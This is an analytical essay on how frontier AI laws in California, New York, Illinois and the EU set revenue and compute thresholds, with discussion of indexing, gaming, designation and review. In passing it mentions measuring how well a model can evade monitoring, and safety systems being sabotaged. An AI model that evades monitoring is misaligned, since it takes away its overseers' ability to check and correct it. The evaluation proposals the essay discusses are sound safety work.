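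New York's original act measured size by spending. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A startup that had spent $150 million on computing but had no revenue could have met that test, but it would not be a large developer under the amended act.

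In the EU, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering seven criteria that include its test performance, number of users and reach. The AI Act presumes that a model's reach is high once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

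None of these laws uses a price index, but SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that figure would have risen each year with California consumer prices. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators added the cost test because computing was getting cheaper, so a test based only on operations would have covered more and more ordinary models.

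A consumer price index was an odd match for that problem. Suppose a training run costs $150 million and the price of computing falls by a quarter each year. Two years later the same run costs $84 million, so it is exempt whether the threshold stays at $100 million or rises to $106 million with 3 percent annual inflation.

### Where the tests came from

The DMA lets a company above its thresholds present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," it is not a gatekeeper. The AI Act gives developers a right of rebuttal in the same words. Both laws also use a figure of 10,000 business users, which is one of the DMA's tests. The recital explaining how the AI Act classifies models does not mention the DMA, but two matches this close are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The number matters less in the AI Act, where it is only one factor the Commission considers when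 deciding whether to designate a model.

California's SB 53 and CCPA both count "annual gross revenues" in "the preceding calendar year". The shared wording may be a stock phrase rather than a borrowing, since the same legislature writes many laws with revenue tests. SB 53 leaves out the CCPA's inflation adjustment. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by or shares a controller with another. That definition closely follows a long-standing US securities rule and is broader than the CCPA's, which also requires a shared brand and shared data.

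Borrowing among the states is much better documented. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's new revenue test as identical to California's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls California's law a model for the Illinois one. All three states use the same $500 million figure, so if it turns out to be wrong, each legislature will have to correct it.

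The compute thresholds have no counterpart in the older regimes. The 10^26 figure appeared in a 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and California legislators later used it too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category.

Financial regulation has had a more visible influence on proposals for who should regulate AI. An article in Lawfare describes how to build a self-regulatory organization for AI developers like the one that oversees US securities brokers. It reports that the executive branch is actively considering the idea. The Cato Institute presents the brokers' regulator as an example of oversight that keeps pace with its industry. But the Lawfare proposal would bind all frontier developers to the new organization's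 rules, so somebody would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the most explicit case for following bank regulation. They would apply AI safety rules to a company based on its size rather than the properties of a particular model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

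Part of their argument is that AI is more like banking than like drugs, because the danger can come from what happens inside the company. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule about the properties of individual models would not cover either failure.

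They also doubt that regulators can define training compute well. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the wasted operations count. It is also unclear whether a model's total should include the compute another model used to write its training material or to find a more efficient design for it. Each state could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

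Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal test that combines both approaches. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text uses the same $1 billion figure. Anthropic had suggested a similar amount in July 2025, the month their paper appeared, so it is unclear whether either influenced the other.

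The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, advised against relying on generic features of a company. SB 53's sponsor used the report's findings in the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law still has a generic revenue test, but it adds a compute test, so a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales is not covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids covering such companies by counting only spending on AI.

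They acknowledge a more serious objection, that dangerous abilities might spread to many smaller developers. They think rules for the largest companies would then still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

They are less worried about gaming. With so few companies at the frontier, they expect an attempt to split one up to be obvious, and courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Merger law gives less reason for confidence. Large technology companies' license-and-hire deals were widely reported and may still fall outside the notification rules, so spotting an attempt helps only if the legal definition is broad enough to cover it.

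The reach of SB 53's definition is also uncertain. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. An AI lab with no revenue would then count as large if a company that controlled it earned more than $500 million. Another lab with no revenue would not count as large if none of its many investors had control, even if it had raised as much money as the first.

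### Too few companies for a bunching study

Researchers could detect bunching among mergers and small banks because they had thousands of observations. By comparison, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten US firms were developing frontier AI.

Suppose 12 developers have revenues between $50 million and $500 billion, with three in each tenfold range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The expected number between $450 million and $500 million, just below the threshold, is 0.14. Without any avoidance, the chance of finding at least one company there is about 13 percent. If avoidance doubled the expected number, the chance would rise only to 24 percent. A researcher who found one company in that band would therefore learn almost nothing about whether companies were avoiding the law.

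There may soon be enough models to study the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. In December 2026 an Anthropic co-founder said that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

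He added that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less. That doesn't look like bunching, which would put models just below the threshold. Gaming would still be hard to rule out without internal documents, since a company could have several reasons for choosing a smaller training run.

### Crossing the line within a year

A revenue test based on the previous calendar year can leave a fast-growing company in the lighter tier for a long time. For example, a hypothetical developer has already trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It earns $10 million in January 2027, and its monthly revenue grows twelvefold a year.

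| Year | Revenue during the year | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $478 million | No |
| 2028 | $5.7 billion | No, because 2027 revenue was below $500 million |
| 2029 | | Yes |

By the time the heavier duties begin, the company is earning more than $1.1 billion a month. The averaging and phase-in periods that applied to SVB caused a similar delay, but SVB's assets took two years to triple.

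Twelvefold growth in a year is rare, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew that much, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to the company's securities filing. The delay made no difference for Anthropic, because it earned nearly three times the threshold in that one quarter of 2025 and so already met the revenue test when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

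The compute test is based on planned rather than past use. New York's definition, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, covers a company once it has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test similarly counts planned spending. A company can predict its research budget for the coming year better than it can predict its sales, though a regulator may find a plan harder to verify than completed accounts.

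Phase-in periods can add to the delay, but Illinois's is short. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large frontier developers there must have an independent audit every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify. In California, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an audit requirement that would not have started until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

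### What indexing would do

At the average growth rates of the past three decades, five years of indexing would move the $500 million revenue test as follows:

Consumer prices: $500 million × 2.11^(5/30) = $566 million

Nominal GDP: $500 million × 3.99^(5/30) = $630 million

The table shows how long Anthropic would take to earn each amount at its average daily revenue in the two quarters.

| Threshold after five years | At the rate of late 2025 | At the rate of late 2026 |
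|---|---|---|
| Static, $500 million | 33 days | 2.7 days |
| Indexed to consumer prices, $566 million | 37 days | 3.1 days |
| Indexed to nominal GDP, $630 million | 41 days | 3.4 days |

The difference between the two indexes matters a great deal for a bank growing 4 percent a year, but it equals about eight hours of Anthropic's recent revenue. A smaller company growing as fast as Anthropic did would increase its annual sales from $500 million to $630 million in about five weeks. Even a company growing 50 percent a year would take only about seven months.

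Indexing would matter more to a developer whose revenue stayed near $500 million for years, perhaps because it sold a specialized model to one industry. If the AI industry matured, many developers could be in that position, and inflation would slowly bring companies that were smaller in real terms under the law. That is a reason to add an index eventually, but it isn't urgent.

A faster index would create the opposite problem. If the threshold had followed Anthropic's revenue, it would have risen from $500 million to about $6.1 billion in a year. A competitor whose annual revenue had grown from $1 billion to $5 billion would have become exempt, even though it probably had a more capable model than before.

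Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based test to need updating less often than a model-based one, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their technology. Anthropic's growth suggests this is true of which companies lead, but not of their finances. The leading developers are so far above the $500 million threshold that its exact level hardly affects them. It does matter for the companies behind them, for which a dollar figure can become outdated quickly.

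### Models without customers

A platform's influence depends on having users, but an AI model can be dangerous before it has any users or revenue. Its developer may use it internally to write software or design the next model, and thieves could copy it.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public model on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. A threshold based on that model's own users or revenue would not have covered it, because it had not been released.

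This gap matters less for an established developer, because California's revenue test applies to the whole company. Once a company counts as large, its published safety framework must also address the risks from models it uses only internally. The gap remains for a new company funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a very capable model and still have no revenue, though it would be subject to SB 53's lighter duties if it passed 10^26 operations.

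The EU's count of business users has the same weakness, since a model can't reach 10,000 businesses until its developer releases it. The compute threshold can apply earlier, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training ends. But the AI Act generally exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market.

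### When training compute stops tracking ability

A compute threshold is useful only if models trained with more computing power are generally more capable. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), this link made regulation easier because governments could track who was buying large amounts of computing power and energy, and roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be.

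Those predictions were mainly about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses whether developers should agree to limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed such limits two weeks earlier.

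Kaplan's data show how much the second stage of training can add to a model's abilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own. Developers who did this would be gaming the limit, since the finished model could be just as capable.

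These comparisons are less damaging to the state laws, which count operations from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A bigger problem is that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, which Kaplan attributes to rapid progress in algorithms. SB 53 covers any developer that has trained even one model above the 10^26 threshold, but the developer must publish a report at release only for models above it. A company that kept every model below the threshold would not be covered at all, even with $17 billion in revenue a quarter.

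That may not describe Anthropic. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest could still be above 10^26. The original post raises a broader concern about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing than people thought, more unmonitored clusters might be able to train one.

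Over time, a fixed compute threshold could cover more companies while missing some of the most capable models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations. As algorithms improve, a model needs fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. If the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations could be matched two years later with about 2 × 10^25. The later model would be exempt in California but still above the EU's threshold.

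Anthropic's proposed federal compute threshold of 10^25 would cover that second model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company's proposed tests would apply to only a small number of developers. The investor David Sacks objected in October to a draft bill with the same compute threshold, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His prediction that the bill would cover more companies over time is plausible if compute is the only test, but much less so if a company must also earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research.

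### Designation and review

Designation would let a regulator cover a capable model that needed little computing power, or a company with no sales. The EU already has this power, but SB 53 doesn't give any California official a similar one. Because so few companies are at the frontier, officials could study each one. The European Commission spends less than €2 million a year on each very large online service it supervises. At that rate, supervising ten AI developers would cost under €20 million a year, though testing models for dangerous abilities probably costs more than supervising a platform.

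Designation can also be slow. The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT, even though it only had to compare a user count with a threshold. A decision about a model's abilities would be easier to dispute in court, and developers planning a training run would be less certain whether the law would apply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. Kaplan would have independent evaluators with access to the lab's internal work measure a finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Outside access would make it harder for a developer to avoid finding out what its model can do. But the evaluators would need access to unreleased models, and a company not yet covered by the law would not have to grant it.

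Periodic review costs less and keeps the rule predictable. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. California's yearly recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes a new statute, and even then New York and Illinois would keep the old definition until their own legislatures acted.
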